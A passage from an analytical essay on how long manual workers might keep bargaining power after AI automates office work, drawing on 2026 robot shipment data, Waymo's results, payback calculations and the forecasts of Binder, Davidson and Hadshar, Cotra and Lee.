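The essay's author is not fully satisfied with this argument because it is hard to disprove. It implies that democracies could look healthy until machines replaced the last drivers and soldiers. Soldiers might also lose their jobs before other manual workers. The armies that Onorato and his co-authors studied shrank because missiles improved, without any robot that could do everything a soldier does.

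Losing office jobs could still make it harder for people to coordinate. Lawyers, teachers, journalists and union staff often organize protests, defend people who are arrested and tell others what happened. In Poland, intellectuals formed a committee in 1976 to give money and legal help to workers the government had punished for striking. Some of its members later advised the shipyard workers whose 1980 strike led to the Solidarity union. The workers could stop the shipyards, but the advisers helped them turn the strike into a national movement.

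However, the leader of that strike, Lech Wałęsa, was an electrician. People can keep organizing after they lose their positions. South Carolina's authorities dismissed Septima Clark, a Black schoolteacher, in 1956 because she would not leave a civil rights organization. She then helped set up schools across the South that taught people to read so they could register to vote. These examples show that professionals can be very useful to a movement, but not that a movement fails when they lose their jobs. AI might replace some of what they provided by helping a lorry driver write a legal complaint or plan a campaign, but it could also help a government watch everyone who tried.

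Nobody has good evidence on which of these effects would be larger. The studies of robots show that displaced workers change their votes, and those of armies and oil suggest that governments treat people better when they depend on those people. But no democracy has ever stopped needing the work, taxes and service of most of its citizens, so the claim that votes would lose their power if one did is a conjecture. The claim that the order of automation would make this loss more or less likely is a second conjecture that depends on the first.

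People who can still refuse to work might not do so for anyone else. In the United States, a 1947 law forbids most strikes in support of workers at another company, and Britain banned such strikes completely in 1990. A lorry driver who refused to work until the government helped unemployed accountants would usually be risking his own job.

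## How long manual work is likely to need people

Pipefitters and other manual workers gain more from a shortage of their labor the longer it lasts. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, and the East Coast dockworkers' contract runs for six. If robots became able to do most manual work two years after AI became able to do most office work, a graduate who switched to a trade would lose her advantage before she qualified. In those two years, most unions could negotiate only one contract, and American voters would elect only one new Congress.

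Over thirty years, workers could also save enough of their high pay to live on the returns. Suppose the shortage raises a plumber's after-tax pay by $40,000 a year, and she invests all of the increase at 5%. After two years she has $82,000, which brings in about $4,000 a year. After thirty years she has about $2.66 million, which brings in about $133,000 a year, enough to live well even if plumbers were no longer needed.

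The gap will close at different times for different jobs. It closes for each job when a machine can do the work for less money than a person, including repairs and other running costs.

### What robots do in late 2026

The number of robots working in factories worldwide reached five million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China.

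Humanoid robots, which have arms and usually legs so that they can work in places built for people, are much newer, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that one research firm counted 19,100 shipped in the first half of 2026 and another counted more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The head of another Chinese industry body put the figure at more than 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

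Counterpoint Research, the source of the 22,000 figure, estimates that shipments nearly quadrupled in a year. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, and that most of the growth came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. Some of those robots may do useful work, and others may be there because customers like to look at them.

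Few humanoids do work that would threaten a manual worker's job. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year. More than 60% went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, and about 19% to guiding visitors and retail. Only about 4,000 robots went to manufacturing (13%) and logistics (5%). Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, similarly reports that most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms.

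Some manufacturers are moving beyond demonstrations of robots. The robot maker Galbot says one of its machines passed acceptance on a production line at the battery company CATL in March. Its competitor UBTech has raised its forecast for 2026 deliveries of factory humanoids from 2,000 to 3,000 units to 5,000. BMW is expanding its tests at plants in South Carolina and Germany (eWeek, *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI*, 2026). But people still work faster than the robots (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026).

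Robot makers rarely publish failures, so a November 2026 trial in a Shanghai convenience store is unusually informative. AgiBot put six humanoid robots on a 24-hour shift there, according to *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026). The robots handled 1,730 tasks in total, and four finished the shift. Of the other two, one could not stock shelves, and the other could not get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop.

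Each working robot did between 12 and 18 tasks an hour, depending on when those two stopped. That may be useful at night in a quiet shop, but a shopkeeper would still need someone nearby. In the same week, two of Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts in a factory for eight hours without a reported malfunction. Xiaomi did not disclose how many parts they sorted, so the test shows that the robots can run for a full shift but not that they can do enough work to justify their cost.

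### Driverless taxis as a test of reliability

Driverless taxis provide better evidence because they carry paying passengers and California requires their operators to report results. Waymo runs them in 15 American cities. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from state filings that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

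In the third quarter, Waymo's cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting even the lightest contact. That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record. Remote staff helped a car about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo also kept them off freeways for more than two months between spring and late July.

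A car can now do most of a taxi driver's job, but it is less clear that it can do so cheaply. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division also contains other businesses, and some of the loss may come from expanding quickly, so these figures do not show what a ride costs Waymo.

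Driverless cars may already be affecting human drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. Other changes in the city could explain part of this. But if Waymo is the main cause, these drivers are losing bargaining power while most accountants still have jobs.

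### Control, hands and repairs

A robot needs software to perceive its surroundings and control its movements, and a body that can do the task and keep doing it. Better AI could improve the software in millions of robots through an update, but an update cannot repair worn-out joints.

If a person can do a job by operating a robot remotely, the robot's hardware is good enough for that job. Binder uses this kind of evidence to argue that hardware is not the bottleneck. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

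These examples show that simple hands can do difficult work, but not that they can do it quickly. As Binder notes, remote control was worth the trouble only where a person could not be present. A farmer with a hook still guides it with a human arm, shoulder and brain.

Many robot parts have become cheap because other industries needed them. In ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, the roboticist Ryan Julian explains that motors developed for power drills and electric skateboards also suit robots, and that cameras that once cost hundreds of dollars now cost two to five. He thinks the larger change is in how robots are controlled. Engineers used to write special software for each task, but a business might eventually collect a week to a month of data and let a general model learn the job.

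However, even a very capable model in a data centre cannot supply all of the control a robot needs. A walking robot may have ten milliseconds to decide where to put its foot, while Julian estimates that consulting a remote computer is practical only for decisions that can wait about a second. A robot's mistakes are also harder to undo than a bad paragraph written by AI, which a lawyer can delete. A robot that breaks a cup by knocking it off a table cannot put it back together.

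Cotra and Lee disagree about how good robot bodies are. Cotra leans towards thinking control is the main bottleneck, as she thinks it was for driverless cars. Lee stresses the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, brings up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that today's sensors cannot record the signals a robot would learn this from. Others reply that robots could use different senses, much as driverless cars supplement cameras with lasers and radar.

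Lee's point about durability is harder to answer. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. Robots would not have to match people in everything, and Lee accepts that cheap, reliable machines with poor hands could do a lot if factories gave their equipment bigger knobs. But robots that often break down would, for now, need people to repair them by hand.

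### Robots that build robots

Binder expects robots to multiply quickly once AI can do all human cognitive work. He counts controlling a robot as cognitive work. Today a company that builds a new factory has to find people to staff it. If robots can staff it, factories can produce both the machines and the workers for more factories.

To estimate how fast this could go, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry uses. Together they show, for example, how much electricity and machinery it takes to make more steel, and how much steel it takes to make more machinery. In his calculation, Binder replaces human workers with robots and computer chips. He then uses a method worked out by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest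 rate at which all the industries could grow together without any running short of inputs.

With only one kind of good, the calculation is short:

doubling time in years = 0.69 / (s × n)

Here n is the value of new goods that a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, after subtracting materials and wear, and s is the share of those goods used to build more machines. The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If n is 0.8 and all of the new goods are used to build more machines, the economy doubles in about ten months. If people consume half of them, it takes about 21 months.

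Binder's full calculation gives a doubling time of roughly a year, or well under two years allowing for construction time. If people consume half of the output, it is 20 months. Without fossil fuels, it would be closer to two years even if people consumed nothing. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change it, because they are a small part of everything the economy would have to build. This partly answers Lee, since robots that wore out quickly would not slow growth much as long as other robots could replace and repair them.

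The estimate is useful for judging how fast an automated economy could grow, but not for predicting when one will exist. Binder treats both 2030 and 2050 as possible dates for the AI he has in mind. If that AI must be able to control robots well, by definition it arrives only after much of the time between automating office work and automating manual work has passed.

### What a robot has to cost

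Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, which suggests why companies would hurry to automate. That price is plausible for a mass-produced robot. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

But the calculation leaves out repairs, electricity, computing and idle time. It also assumes that the robot works as fast as a person and needs no supervision. In the last two rows below, the robot works half the hours in a week at half a person's speed, and a person who earns $1,200 a week looks after either ten robots or one.

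| Robot | Labour replaced per week | Cost of minding it | Weekly saving | Time to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works nonstop at human speed | $5,040 | $0 | $5,040 | 6 weeks |
| Works one 40-hour shift at human speed | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 | 25 weeks |
| Half the hours, half the speed, one minder for ten robots | $1,260 | $120 | $1,140 | 26 weeks |
| Half the hours, half the speed, one minder for each robot | $1,260 | $1,200 | $60 | Nearly 10 years |

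Whether a robot needs a human attendant affects its economics far more than its speed does. A slow robot that rarely needs help is still well worth buying, but the same robot with its own attendant would probably wear out before it had paid for itself. The Shanghai robot that walked out of the shop therefore matters, even though four of the six finished, because a robot that might do that needs someone to watch it.

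Seasonal work is harder to automate for the reason David gave for the reaper. If the nonstop robot in the top row could pick strawberries for only two weeks a year, it would need three seasons to pay for itself, and the one-shift robot would need more than twelve.

### How fast the number of robots could double

In their Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reach a result close to Binder's using rougher methods. They assume today's robot technology and plentiful AI to control the robots.

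One method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce the equivalent of those buildings and equipment. Davidson and Hadshar think much better planning by AI could make this two to four times faster.

The other method, like Binder's calculation, estimates how long a robot takes to pay for itself. It assumes that a $100,000 humanoid does the work of six people, each earning $40,000 a year, because it works day and night and is twice as productive per hour. The robot would then earn back its price in five months. The estimate rises to between one and two years because new factories are expensive, especially when built in a hurry. It then falls to about a year because AI would do much of the engineering and planning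 that makes up a robot's price today.

They put less weight on this estimate than on the first, and elsewhere in the same note they settle on "a few years" for the first doubling. They expect later doublings to be faster, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. They suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can. The comparison with animals is a weak guide to factories, because making more robots requires chip plants.

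Even if manufacturers shipped 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, close to what Counterpoint's figures imply for the whole year, and none ever wore out, the robots would take time to reach most workplaces.

| Growth in yearly shipments | Year in which the total passes 100 million |
|---|---|
| Quadruple every year, about the recent pace | 2032 |
| Double every year | 2036 |
| Double every two years | 2045 |
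| Grow by 7% a year | 2099 |

The International Federation of Robotics forecasts that industrial robot installations will grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. This is the most recent forecast with specific dates, and the growth is far from explosive. But it covers only three years in a mature industry, so it is weak evidence about how quickly a new kind of robot could spread.

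If each robot lasted only two years, the date in the second row would be just one year later, because most of the robots in use would be new. So if poor durability delays robots, it is more likely to be because they are too expensive to buy than because they wear out faster than factories can replace them.

### Why Lee expects it to take decades

Lee is cautious because some machines have worked well and still spread slowly. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee is not sure why, but he suspects that maintenance needed too much human labour for such a low-margin business.

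Waymo had a different problem, which was that nobody could predict how long the last 1% of situations would take to solve. By Lee's account, its software handled the other 99% correctly about ten years ago. Lee thinks no working humanoid prototype has all the relevant human abilities yet. Once one does, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable machines.

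He also thinks much of what workers know has never been written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies have a strong reason to train AI on such knowledge, since chip factories cannot keep up with demand. She also expects AI to become good at learning an unfamiliar job by reading about it, doing it badly at first and improving.

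Her reply is convincing for chip factories, where understanding one machine's quirks may be worth millions of dollars. It is less convincing for jobs like connecting cables under houses or replacing them on telephone poles. Those jobs are spread over many places that all differ a little, and no single place would repay much investment. A general-purpose robot could make the investment worthwhile by learning from all of them at once.

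Lee expects most companies to prefer specialised robots, such as an arm fixed to the floor or a self-driving lorry, with a person to bring the parts or unload the cargo. He thinks such machines will do 95% to 99% of a job for a long time before anything does the rest. This supports his view that people will remain necessary, but it is not very reassuring for manual workers. If machines did 95% of the work in a warehouse, it would need one worker instead of twenty, unless it handled far more goods. The remaining worker could stop the whole warehouse by walking out, but the nineteen who lost their jobs might be willing to replace her.

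### What the forecasts are about

Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could keep themselves going and grow in number without any human labour. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

Both forecasts are for when robots could mine the quartz, make the chips, run the power stations and repair one another even if every person on Earth had died. Most manual workers would lose their bargaining power well before that, once cheap robots worked in most warehouses, kitchens and building sites. Lee's forecast of 50 years therefore doesn't mean that plumbers will keep their bargaining power for 50 years. Cotra's forecast of ten years also includes the possibility that superintelligent AI skips ordinary robots and invents tiny self-copying machines, so it depends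 only partly on whether humanoid robots get better hands.

Lee comes closer to estimating the gap itself. He guesses that a society run on AI-directed labour would be possible at least a decade before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost. That minimum is longer than the five years Leicht guesses between his two phases, and much shorter than the eighty years in Bara's example.

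Julian guesses that a robot able to read the manual and assemble furniture it has never seen is "maybe 10 to 20 years out". Newman (2026) is also sceptical in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*. He points out that anyone can try a chatbot, but almost nobody outside the industry can try a capable robot, so people judge robots by videos, which may show the one success in a hundred attempts.

### What to watch in the next few years

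Waymo's growth is a good test of whether working robots spread slowly. The company plans to expand its fleet from about 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a Semafor report described in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Lee's argument about scaling will look weaker if Waymo meets these targets and its cars need less remote help and drive fewer miles empty, but stronger if the fleet falls far short or keeps losing money.

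Who buys humanoids, and whether they buy more, matters more than how many are shipped. A short gap would become more likely if factories and warehouses bought much more than 18% of humanoids, if makers published how long their robots run between repairs, and if one person could look after ten or twenty robots. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. Cotra would push her dates back if general-purpose robot software stopped improving for a couple of years. She also wants a chart of how quickly robot hands are improving, which would help settle whether bodies or control are holding robots back.

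If specialised robots improved quickly but companies bought few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people still had an essential part to play, while Cotra would care more about whether machines of any kind were taking over the remaining tasks. She suggests tracking how many people the world's AI systems depend on, from miners to power-station staff, and guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, each of those people would be very hard to do without, but a company could also afford to pay them all a fortune to stay at work.
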